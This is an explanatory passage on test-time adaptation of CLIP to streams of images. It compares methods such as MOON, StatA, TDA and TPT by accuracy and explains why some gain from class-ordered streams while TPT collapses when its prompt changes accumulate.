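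In the first column, MOON scores 1.3 points above CLIP but 0.5 below StatA and 1.2 below TDA. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall against StatA and TDA to the anchor weights, which favour small sets of effective classes. The formula supports their explanation. If a class has only one image in a batch of 128, and CLIP recognises that image with 90% confidence, the class's anchor weight is about 12.6 and its mean moves 7% of the way to the image. StatA would move it halfway. When many classes have only one or two images each, MOON learns very little from any of them.

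Methods designed to adapt CLIP to a stream of test images often improve accuracy only slightly, even when the class proportions haven't been altered. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 of them using the same prompts and models. On ten specialised datasets, a small version of CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy without adaptation. TPT, an early method that tunes the text prompt separately for each image, reached 57.8%, and the best of the others reached 59.4%.

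*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is a controlled study that put more than 20 methods into one code base and tested those that depend on earlier images on streams with correlated labels. Most performed close to plain CLIP and became slightly worse as the correlation grew stronger. They avoided the severe collapse that classical test-time adaptation often suffers, probably because CLIP's text vectors already provide a usable classifier, so the methods do not have to relearn one. But most made no use of the correlation, even though a run of fifty deer, for example, is strong evidence about the next photograph.

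Only StatA and MOON benefited more as the stream became more strongly ordered by class. They reached 53.5% and 71.0% when the classes arrived one after another. The study shares two authors with the MOON paper, so it does not independently confirm MOON's lead. Its finding about the other methods agrees with the table above, which includes results from Zanella's group.

StatA and MOON get part of their advantage from processing all 128 images before labelling any, whereas a method such as TDA can label each image as it arrives. Huang, Liu and colleagues also built a version of MOON that stores past images and labels new ones one at a time. On ImageNet streams with a concentration of 0.01, it scored 73.0%, against 76.5% for the batch version and 69.6% for StatA. On textures, it was only 0.6 points better than plain CLIP.

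CLIP's text vectors no longer keep a method stable once it overwrites the prompts that produce them. TPT normally discards its prompt changes after every image. When the June 2026 study let them accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%.
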